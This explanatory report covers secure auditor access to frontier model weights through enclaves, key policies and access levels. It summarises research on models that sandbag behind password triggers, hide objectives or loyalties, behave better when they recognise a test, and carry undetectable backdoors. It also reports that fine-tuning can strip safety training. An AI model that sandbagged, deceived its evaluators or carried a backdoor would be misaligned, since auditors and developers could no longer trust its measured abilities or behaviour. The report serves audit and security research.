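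OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. This is better evidence that the protocol works on real hardware, but it comes from the company selling the technology. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the software produced identical output across 5,948 files, the kind of comparison that Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose. Help Net Security notes that a signature still looks valid if an attacker made it with a key extracted from the hardware.

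### Two requests from the same auditor

Suppose a developer has approved version 1.4 of an audit program, whose measurement begins with 7c1e. On Monday, the auditor starts the program and receives the key. That evening, an engineer updates one library, which draws charts. On Tuesday, the auditor tries again on the same machine with the same credentials, and the measurement begins with b0d4.

| Check | Monday | Tuesday |
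|---|---|---|
| Auditor's credentials | Valid | Valid |
| Nonce | Fresh | Fresh |
| Processor and GPU | Genuine, protection on | Genuine, protection on |
| Program measurement | 7c1e…, on the list | b0d4…, not on the list |
| Decision | Release the key | Refuse |

A server that checked only identity would have released the key on both days. Siddique ran a similar comparison with version 0.28.2 of the manifest's reference software. The broker released the placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused it for the changed one. The stated reason was that the changed measurement was not on the accepted list. The evidence was synthetic, so the result shows how the decision rule works, but not that it protects a real model.

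The measurement doesn't show how much the auditor's software has changed. A new chart library and a hidden function that uploads the weights would each produce an unfamiliar hash. Somebody has to review the new version, and the parties then have to sign an updated policy. If each approval takes two days and the auditor updates its tools three times, a ten-day audit loses six days to waiting.

To avoid these delays, the developer could approve a general programming environment and let the auditor run any script inside it. The measurement would stay the same from day to day, but it would no longer identify the code that reads the weights. The developer would then rely much more on restricting what can leave the enclave.

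A measurement doesn't show that a program is harmless, so version 1.4 also needs a review. The Agentic AI Foundation article recommends checking programs that serve customers for ways to export weights or keys. Audit tools need an even closer review because they are meant to read the model's internals.

### What revocation can and cannot undo

A developer may want to revoke an auditor's credentials after a contract ends, a program's measurement after someone finds a bug, or the approval of a type of processor after an attack. In each case, the authorisation server removes an entry from an allowlist or adds one to a blocklist, then refuses later requests that depend on whatever was revoked.

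Revocation stops the server from releasing keys in future, but it cannot recall a key already released or a model already decrypted. If the server released the key after checking only the auditor's identity, the auditor's computer has the key and probably the plaintext too, so the auditor can keep working without contacting the server again.

Renewable permission lets a developer end an audit already under way. If the enclave must renew its permission every 30 minutes and the developer revokes it five minutes after a renewal, the program can run for another 25 minutes. A shorter interval reduces this delay but makes the audit more vulnerable to faults. With renewal every five minutes, a ten-minute network failure would shut the program down, and the auditor would have to attest again and reload the model.

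Renewal works only while the weights remain inside an enclave whose program follows the rules. It has no effect on a copy that someone has taken out.

### Splitting a key between several parties

If an authorisation server holds the whole data key, a dishonest employee or an intruder might be able to make it release the key without any checks. The developer can reduce this risk by splitting the key into shares held by different parties. The manifest's two signatures don't provide this protection, since they show that two parties agreed on the policy, but one broker still handles the whole key.

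The usual method, Shamir's secret sharing, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 42. The developer picks a random slope, say 15, and draws the line that starts at 42 and rises by 15 at each step:

*f*(*x*) = 42 + 15*x*

The three shares are points on this line: *f*(1) = 57 for the developer, *f*(2) = 72 for an independent custodian and *f*(3) = 87 for a public authority. If the developer and the authority agree to a release, they combine their shares. 57 and 87 differ by 30 over two steps, so the slope is 15. Subtracting 15 from 57 gives *f*(0) = 42, which is the key. Any other pair of shareholders would get the same key.

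One share alone reveals nothing about the key. Someone who has only the 57 can draw a line through it from any starting key, such as a key of 10 with a slope of 47. For this to hold exactly, the arithmetic has to wrap around like the hours on a clock. The example could wrap around at the prime number 97, with every slope from 0 to 96 equally likely. A real 32-byte key needs a prime with more than 70 digits.

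If each party has an independent 1% chance of losing its share to a thief in a given year, the chance that thieves get at least two of the three is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single party that holds the whole key. Two-of-three sharing is also more reliable. If each party is unreachable 5% of the time, sharing would delay about one request in 140, while a single key holder would delay one in 20. The 0.03% and one-in-140 figures are too optimistic if the parties use the same cloud provider or software, since one failure could then affect all of them.

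If the parties combine their shares on an ordinary server, an intruder there can steal the whole key. Each party could instead check the enclave's attestation for itself and encrypt its share under the enclave's temporary public key, so that only the enclave would rebuild the key. Splitting gives no further protection after that, because the enclave needs the complete key to decrypt the model.

With two-of-three sharing, the custodian and the authority can open the model against the developer's wishes, so the developer can't block an audit. Many developers would probably refuse this arrangement. To give the developer a veto, the parties can use a key made of two components that are both necessary. The developer keeps one component, and the custodian and the authority each get a copy of the other. However, if the developer's component is lost and there is no backup, the encrypted file becomes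 permanently unreadable.

### A release policy for an auditor

An audit needs different release terms from ordinary customer use. The table compares sample audit and customer policies for the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier worked example.

| Term | Auditor | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One named version, with the hash of its plaintext weights | Any version under the contract |
| Requester | Named members of the audit team | The customer's service account |
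| Software | Audit program 1.4, with listed tools and fixed launch arguments | The developer's program for answering queries |
| Hardware | Approved processor and GPU, protection on, current firmware | The same |
| Time | 1 to 14 March, renewal every 30 minutes | Length of the contract, renewal every day |
| Access to internals | Weights, activations and gradients, inside the enclave only | None |
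| Output | Charts and statistics, at most 50 megabytes a day | Answers to approved callers |
| Log | Key releases, tools used, amount of data exported | Key releases and errors, without prompts or answers |

The auditor's policy names one version because the findings apply only to the weights that the auditor examined. If the developer released a newer model halfway through the audit, the auditor might examine only part of each. Customers usually want updates, so they would find this restriction inconvenient.

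The authorisation server can enforce only some of these terms itself. When a request arrives, it can check the requester, the model, the date, the hardware and the measurement. It doesn't monitor what the auditor does afterwards, so the audit program has to enforce the limits on output and keep the log. The server therefore releases the key only to a program that contains those controls. The 50-megabyte limit must be part of the measured code or its fixed arguments, because if it were in an ordinary settings file, the auditor could raise it without changing the measurement.

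At 50 megabytes a day, an auditor could export at most 700 megabytes in two weeks, or 0.5% of the model file. The limit would prevent anyone from copying the whole model through the approved channel. It would not protect a small but valuable part, such as a 200-megabyte weight matrix, which an auditor could export in four days, so the policy also restricts output to charts and statistics. The rules for a customer's program can be stricter because the program doesn't need to export internals. NVIDIA gives it a narrow web connection for approved callers and blocks the administrative ports.

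It is harder to decide what to log. NVIDIA excludes prompts, responses, keys and model data from its logs, which suits a customer with confidential documents. A developer that suspects an auditor of copying weights would want more detail, including which tools the auditor ran. OPAQUE (2026) has announced a format called TRACE for signed records of the software that ran, the policies in force and the tools that an AI agent used. A similar record could be used in an audit, but a detailed list of tools and inputs might also reveal to the developer what the auditor was testing. The parties could encrypt the sensitive part of the log under a key shared between the auditor and an independent custodian, and open it only in a dispute.

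The policy should also require a reason for every refusal. NVIDIA asks for responses that distinguish between a release, a denial and a failure in another service, and that include a request number and the policy version. An auditor that loses two days of access can then show whether its own software changed, the developer withdrew permission or the server broke down.

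## What can an auditor learn from a decrypted model that queries do not show?

An auditor who can only send prompts learns how a model responds to the prompts they think to try. With access to the model's internals, the auditor can also inspect the computation behind an answer, alter it while it runs, and train the model further. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, further training revealed abilities that prompting had missed, but several other methods did no better than well-designed prompts. Most of these methods don't require giving the auditor a copy of the weights.

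### The analyses and what each one needs

Although the machine that runs these analyses must hold the plaintext weights, the auditor often needs less, especially when working through somebody else's machine.

| Analysis | How it works | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | A simple classifier learns from labelled examples to recognise a property, such as dishonesty, in the model's activations | Activations |
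| Sparse autoencoder | A second network splits the activations into many separate features, which people or another model then label by topic | Activations, in large numbers |
| Steering | The auditor adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs and compares the answers | Activations, with permission to change them |
| Gradient-based search | Gradients show which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, and a program makes those changes step by step | Gradients |
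| Fine-tuning | The auditor trains the model on new examples and checks whether an ability appears | A way to update the weights, but not to read them |
| Adding noise | The auditor changes the weights slightly at random and checks whether test scores rise | A way to alter the weights, but not to read them |
| Comparing two versions | The auditor subtracts one version's weights from the other's to find where training changed the model | Both sets of weights |

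Probes are usually linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and adds up the results, and a high total suggests that the property is present. To make a steering pattern for honesty, for example, researchers subtract the activations for a dishonest answer from those for an honest one. They then add the difference to the model's activations while it answers a new question.

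Subtracting one version's weights from another's shows where the developer changed the model and by how much, but not what the change does. To find that out, auditors compare the two versions' activations or outputs on the same text, which they can do without receiving the weights.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts techniques by the access they require. It describes "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model indirectly but can't copy its weights. The paper says this is enough for gradient-based attacks, interpretability work and fine-tuning.

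### The argument against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter. Black-box tests have missed jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors for this reason.

An auditor without internal access also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. A thief who steals the weights gets the model without the filter. A model that its developer has trained to pass known test questions may still have the fault those questions were meant to detect.

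Casper and colleagues argue that access to a model's internals helps with each of these problems. Gradients make it more efficient to search for harmful prompts, interpretability tools show some of the reasoning behind an answer, and fine-tuning brings out abilities that safety training has suppressed. They also call for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results.

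*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum needed for an informative audit. Queries work on any kind of model, carry less risk than deeper access and show how the system would behave in practice. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access. The two positions are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is about how often an auditor with access to a model's internals finds something that a skilled auditor without it would miss. Researchers have tested this by planting faults in models and asking others to find them.

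### The audit for a hidden objective

Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It also trained the model not to reveal this objective. Other teams, who didn't know the objective, then investigated the model with behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data.

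*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 52 hidden biases and that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. The team without the data failed. The audit is therefore better evidence for outside-the-box access than for decrypting weights, and it can't show how much the weights contributed by themselves. A developer could give an auditor samples of training data without decrypting the model, although the data may be a trade secret too.

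### Models that score below their ability

A model is sandbagging when it performs worse on a test than it could. If a model sandbags on a test of, say, hacking skills, the developer may release it with too few safeguards. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic staged a contest to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*).

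A red team prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. The two sandbagging models were Cedar and Oak. Cedar, which had 70 billion weights, imitated a model with eight billion on almost every test unless the prompt began with a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and it regained its full ability when the tool descriptions in the prompt were indented by two spaces instead of the usual four, which served as its password.

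The other three models were harmless, but the red team had made them look suspicious. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple switched between languages. Yew was a copy of the small model that Cedar imitated, padded with layers that did nothing, so it looked large but performed like a small one.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe activations. In the second, it had another 80 and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

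| Model | Sandbagging? | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have given two or three correct answers. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team's percentages probably overstate how sure it was.

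The activations did contain a warning sign about Cedar. The blue team had built probes by recording each model's activations while it was told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high scores across many tests, more consistently than they did any other model. But they also reacted to the double negatives of Baobab and Oak, and the team had no reliable way to tell false alarms from real ones, so it didn't trust the probes enough to act on them.

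Fine-tuning exposed Cedar. The blue team trained it repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, written by a stronger model, and Cedar's scores then rose sharply across several tests. After the game, the researchers tried the same method on Oak, and its score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 percentage points. The blue team would probably have caught Oak this way, but it ran out of time to set up training for tests that use tools.

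A rise in the score doesn't prove sandbagging. Baobab gained ten points on a set of hard science questions after the same treatment, and the small reference model gained ten on a reasoning test. Oak gained about 35 points, far more than the 13 its password unlocked, so the training had taught it something as well as removing the restraint. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. For many audits, removing it is enough. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack needs its highest score and doesn't need to know why an earlier score was low.

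Other methods that use internals did less well when the researchers tried them afterwards. Adding noise to the weights raised the best score by an average of 9.4% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and by 3.8% where it wasn't, but the two sets of results overlapped too much for the method to be reliable. Sparse autoencoders found features related to errors and hedging in Cedar and Oak. In the original, untampered model, they found a strong feature for refusing unethical requests. An auditor could easily have mistaken this feature for a sign of sandbagging, although the model hadn't refused anything.

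The contest involved only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one blue team, so its success rates don't show how often real audits would fail. It also differed from a real audit in ways that could make detection harder or easier. The red team could train sandbagging into a model directly, which probably made it harder to spot than sandbagging that arises by accident. But the rules banned training a model to defeat probes, and a dishonest developer would face no such ban. Models locked with a password may also be easier to unlock by fine-tuning than models that sandbag for other reasons.

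### When better questions worked best

Queries did better in the largest comparison so far. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight model. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was then trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

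With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It removes the chat format and has the target model continue a wide range of raw text openings written by a helper model. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other supplies the first words of the target's answer. None of these tools needs access to the model's internals, but they do need a more flexible interface than a normal chat window.

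How much white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the target. When models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, five white-box tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and received the same training against confession. Where that training was stronger, the agent did between three and four percentage points worse with white-box tools than without them. Steering models towards honesty was the least helpful, with an overall success rate of 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

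How much white-box tools help depends on the behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs by chatting and in eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which had picked out features about regulation and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes activations in plain language, and in 15 with each of two query tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another.

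The investigating agent was part of the problem. In one case, a sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which pointed directly to a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the clue. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a more capable agent or a human expert might have made better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way a tool presents its results to matter less as agents improve.

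The choice of faults also helps explain why AuditBench and the sandbagging contest support different conclusions. Each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours shows up in the model's answers once somebody finds the right prompt, so a tool that tries many prompts works well. In the contest, Cedar's wrong answers looked like those of a weaker model, so the text gave no sign of sandbagging.

Queries can also miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights trained to serve a particular party's interests under specific conditions. Fixed sets of questions and an automated auditing program both missed the loyalty until the auditors knew whom the model favoured. Even when they also knew the conditions that triggered it, the evidence was unclear, because a 1.5-billion-weight model without this training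 gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of trials. These results do not show that access to the weights would have solved the problem.

### Comparing versions through their output scores

An auditor can sometimes get the benefit of comparing two models without receiving the weights or activations of either. Kocher and colleagues use logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. For each token *v*, they calculate:

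Δ(*v*) = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on cake recipes, and an auditor gives both the original and the fine-tuned model the text "The weather today is". The score for "sunny" rises from 8.0 to 8.1, while the score for "cake" rises from −2.0 to 1.5. The fine-tuned model is still about 700 times more likely to continue with "sunny", so someone reading its answers would almost never see the difference. But the increase, Δ, is 3.5 for "cake" and only 0.1 for "sunny". The method lists the tokens with the largest increases at each position in a large collection of ordinary text, then finds the tokens that appear on these lists most often.

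This method worked better than an earlier one that compares the two models' activations. It did better both when the fine-tuning data was pure and when it was diluted with twice as much unrelated text, which makes the signal fainter. On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases without anyone specifying what to look for. In a model trained on false facts about both baking and computer code, a variant of the method separated the two subjects. It also found a group of words in capitals from the headings of the training documents.

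An auditor could do the same with log-probabilities, which many developers find easier to provide. They differ from logits only by an amount that is the same for every token at a given position, so the ranking doesn't change. The interface would have to return a value for every token, not just the most likely few. The developer must also supply the earlier version. Any fault already present in that version would cancel out.

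### Models that recognise a test

Some recent models can tell when they are being tested and behave better as a result. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* bases its argument on this behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published the article in May 2026 with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, a black-box result is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

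Apollo supports this with an experiment it ran with OpenAI on the model o3. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the rate changed in both directions when the researchers edited the reasoning, the results are good evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour and doesn't just coincide with good behaviour.

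A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model put into words. Later, using a tool that translates activations into sentences, Anthropic found such signs 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the activation patterns linked to test recognition, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

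Apollo Research therefore asks for access to unedited chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and intermediate activations. If a developer has built a way to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to use it too. Its general rule is that outsiders should get access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but the argument for equal access is sound. Anthropic itself did the work on Mythos Preview, and an outsider without access to activations can't check the 6.5% figure.

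Apollo's claim that activations are harder to disguise than outputs is less certain. The sandbagging contest showed that a habit as trivial as using double negatives can set off a deception probe. Taylor and colleagues also cite earlier research in which training hid a model's behaviour from detectors that read its internals. A figure such as 6.5% depends on how often the detector is wrong, which is hard to measure when nobody knows what the model has recognised.

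None of Apollo's requests requires the auditor to have the weights. The auditor can edit the chain of thought through an interface that accepts altered reasoning, and steering can run on the developer's machines.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, so that developers and evaluators could state exactly what an audit involved. The levels build on black-box, grey-box and white-box access and also cover information and time. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

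| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, chain of thought, versions from earlier in training, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, log-probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, filter responses | All activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards a goal the auditor defines, direct access to filters |
| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests | Methods behind the internal tests, tool configurations | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports |
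| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the audit |

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 achievable for leading developers now. They call AL3 experimental and say that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Practice fell short of even AL1 in some respects; evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week.

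Casper and colleagues place all fine-tuning at the white-box end, whereas Charnock and colleagues put ordinary fine-tuning in AL2, the grey-box level, and reserve AL3, the white-box level, for auditors who also choose the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. The one-example training that exposed Cedar would therefore need only AL2. The comparison of output scores would also need only AL2, provided the developer returned log-probabilities for every token. AuditBench's best tools do not need access to the model's internals. Probing and steering are the main methods that require AL3, and their record is mixed.

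AL3 is therefore easiest to justify when there is a specific reason to doubt the tests at lower levels, such as signs that a model recognises them. A developer that wants to limit decryption could start an audit at AL2 and agree in advance on which findings would move it to AL3.

### Backdoors that survive inspection of the weights

Even an auditor with complete access to a model can, in principle, miss a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company plants a backdoor and can then sell applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, that guarantees approval. The bank tests the model thoroughly and finds nothing wrong.

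They define "undetectable" by comparing the backdoored model with one that an honest company would have produced. Let *D* be any test that runs in a reasonable time and returns 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test:

Pr[*D*(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[*D*(honest model) = 1] ≈ 0

An auditor's test then raises the alarm equally often for both models, so an alarm carries no information.

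Goldwasser and colleagues give one way to backdoor any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The backdoored model essentially checks whether small details of the input form a valid digital signature and changes its answer if they do. Only someone with the secret key can produce such an input, and an auditor limited to queries can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof doesn't cover auditors with white-box access, who can read the weights and might notice the signature check, so the construction is an argument for giving auditors that access.

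Other constructions remain hidden even from an auditor who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. One applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws random numbers, uses them to turn each input into a long list of cosines, and learns only how much weight to give each cosine. The attacker trains the model honestly on the real data but carefully chooses the "random" numbers.

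In a simplified example, the attacker picks a small secret change to the input and selects the numbers so that this change shifts every cosine by half a wave, which reverses its sign. Suppose a loan application produces the cosines −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, and the model has learned the weights 2, 1 and −1. The total is −1.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.8, and the bank refuses the loan because the total is negative. After the secret change, the cosines are 0.8, −0.3 and 0.5, the total is 0.8 and the bank approves the loan. Because every cosine changes sign, the total does too, whatever weights the model learns.

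The auditor can see all the numbers, but they look random. To tell them apart from numbers chosen without a backdoor, the auditor would have to solve a lattice problem, a kind of geometric puzzle in many dimensions that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. Repeating the training with the same numbers wouldn't help, because it would reproduce the same backdoored model.

The result assumes that the lattice problem is hard, that the auditor has limited computing power, and that the attacker controls the random numbers. Nobody has proved that the lattice problem is hard, although widely used cryptography relies on similar assumptions. The white-box proofs cover only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The proof for the second kind instead assumes that a hidden cluster in a random network is hard to find.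 Neither proof covers the large language models that auditors are asked to examine, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave other training methods as an open question.

Given this theorem, an auditor who finds no backdoor can't conclude from that alone that there is none. An honest report would state which methods the auditor used, for how long, and what kinds of backdoor they could have found. Inspecting weights can still be useful. A backdoor planted by ordinary training may leave traces, and most of what auditors look for, such as dangerous knowledge or a tendency to flatter, isn't a cryptographic backdoor.

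Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it. One is to train the model a little further, but they prove that a version of the signature backdoor survives this. Another is to add random noise to each input, which can help if the owner knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are, but an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for it. A third is for the developer to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure correctly, using random numbers that it didn't choose alone. That would block the attack on random Fourier features, but the parties have to arrange it before training begins, so it's too late for an auditor who first receives the model as a finished, encrypted file.

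## What does the developer risk when an auditor decrypts the model?

A stolen or leaked copy of a model's weights keeps working whatever the developer does next. By contrast, a company can change a stolen password or repair a software flaw after its details leak.

### A copy that works without its owner

The research organisation RAND (2024), in a report on securing model weights, names only two things a thief needs besides the weights. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The thief avoids the much larger cost of training. RAND cites reported costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

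A developer that serves a model from its own machines can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this with a stolen copy. The copy keeps any refusals the developer trained into the weights, but the thief can train them away. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from a taskforce at the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a 2023 experiment in which Simon Lermen and colleagues used fine-tuning to undo the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model with 70 billion weights. It also describes WormGPT, a criminal tool whose creator claimed to have fine-tuned the openly available model GPT-J on data about malware. A thief could fine-tune stolen weights in the same way.

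A website can take down a leaked file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can post it again. The damage may shrink as newer models surpass the stolen one. Until then, the developer can only compete against copies of its own model and warn others about what the model can do. These risks don't apply to a model whose weights the developer has already published. RAND's report excludes such models because guarding one copy doesn't protect weights that anyone can download.

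### Leaks after authorised sharing

Two prominent language models leaked after their developers shared them with outsiders. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors. But the upload looks deliberate, though Meta may have been careless in distributing the model.

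The second leak came from a customer of the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-weight model on Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The files were a quantised version, which stores the weights less precisely to save space, and another user soon shared an unquantised one. The original files were still online when the article was published. Mensch apparently didn't ask for their removal and suggested only that the poster might credit Mistral.

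The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognise its own model. A watermark may deter a recipient who fears discovery, but it can't undo a leak. Encrypting the model for delivery would not have prevented the leak if the customer's staff could read the decrypted weights. An auditor with a decrypted copy on its own machine could leak it in the same way.

A more recent case involved a contractor but no weights. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider report that a company working for Anthropic had left a folder open to the public. The folder contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's models, and Business Insider found no evidence that anyone had misused it. They also note that companies disclose few incidents involving advanced models. The public record is therefore too incomplete to establish how often authorised recipients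 leak, and a short list of known cases is weak evidence that leaks are rare.

### Who might try to steal the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and sorted attackers into five categories by the resources behind their operations. The last column of this table gives invented examples of how each category might target an audit firm.

| RAND category | Who it includes | Example at an audit firm |
|---|---|---|
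| OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | An automated scan finds a server with outdated software |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Someone tries passwords from an old data breach |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled insiders | An unhappy employee copies the model |
| OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies on routine operations | A foreign agency gets in through the firm's software supplier |
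| OC5 | The most capable states on their few top-priority operations | An agency combines undiscovered software flaws with a recruit on the staff |

RAND also defines five security levels, each meant to stop the attackers in the matching category. Level three is the lowest one designed to stop insiders, and it requires a company's suppliers to be about as secure as the company. By that standard, a developer that has reached level three would undo much of its work by sending the weights to an auditor at level two. RAND lists less secure copies of sensitive data as one way attackers get around a strong security system, since a thief can steal whichever copy is easiest to reach.

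Attackers have reached large organisations through their contractors. RAND describes how hackers used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to enter the US Office of Personnel Management, in a breach that affected tens of millions of records. A small audit firm may be honest and competent but unable to afford the defences of a company worth billions, so checking its character doesn't establish whether its network can keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

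### Four ways to give an auditor access

What an auditor could carry off depends largely on where the decrypted weights are and what the auditor can do there.

| Where the auditor works | What a dishonest auditor could take | What an outside thief could attack |
|---|---|---|
| On its own machines, with a decrypted copy | The whole model, during the audit or years later | The auditor's computers, backups and staff |
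| At the developer's site | Notes, photographs and memories, plus files if a personal device can connect | The developer's premises and machines |
| Over a remote connection to the developer's machines | Everything the interface returns, including anything on the screen | The auditor's login or laptop, and the interface |
| Through an enclave | Whatever the output rules allow | The enclave's hardware, its software and its output channel |

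Putting a copy of the model on the auditor's machines gives the auditor the most freedom but protects the developer least. A contract can require the auditor to delete the weights, but the developer can't reliably check that no other copy exists. RAND recommends storing weights only on servers from its second security level upwards, which would rule out an auditor's laptop.

RAND expects the most advanced models to take up terabytes, so copying one at the developer's site takes time and is easier to notice. But a visitor could still bring in a tool such as a $180 USB cable with a hidden chip that lets someone control a computer remotely. RAND's fourth security level bans personal devices near the machines that hold the weights.

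An on-site auditor who reads design documents may learn something valuable to a competitor without touching the weights, and searching visitors doesn't stop them from remembering what they read. RAND points out that an engineer can leave the building with a model's architecture memorized. A later RAND report adds that weights can be kept in one guarded place, whereas the know-how behind them is spread across code, documents, conversations and people.

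Remote access keeps the weights on the developer's machines, but the protection depends on the interface. An auditor who can open a command line and read any file can copy the weights out over the same connection. RAND's third security level requires people who work with the weights to use software that makes copying difficult. The developer also has to close the auditor's account on time. Hurel and colleagues call the danger of a forgotten account "access persistence" and recommend credentials that expire automatically.

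An enclave can protect the weights from both the host and the auditor. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this technology was an important next step, although in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use. The protection depends on how well the hardware resists attack and how much data the enclave lets out.

### What RUSI's taskforce found

The RUSI taskforce, supported by Google, held workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts. Hurel and colleagues used the results to rate how much each type of access contributes to each security risk.

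| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | High |

They consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest type of access overall, because someone could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. An auditor can avoid much of this danger by working on a separate copy that never goes into production. The developer then has another copy to guard, which may be more dangerous than the original if the auditor has fine-tuned it to stop refusing requests.

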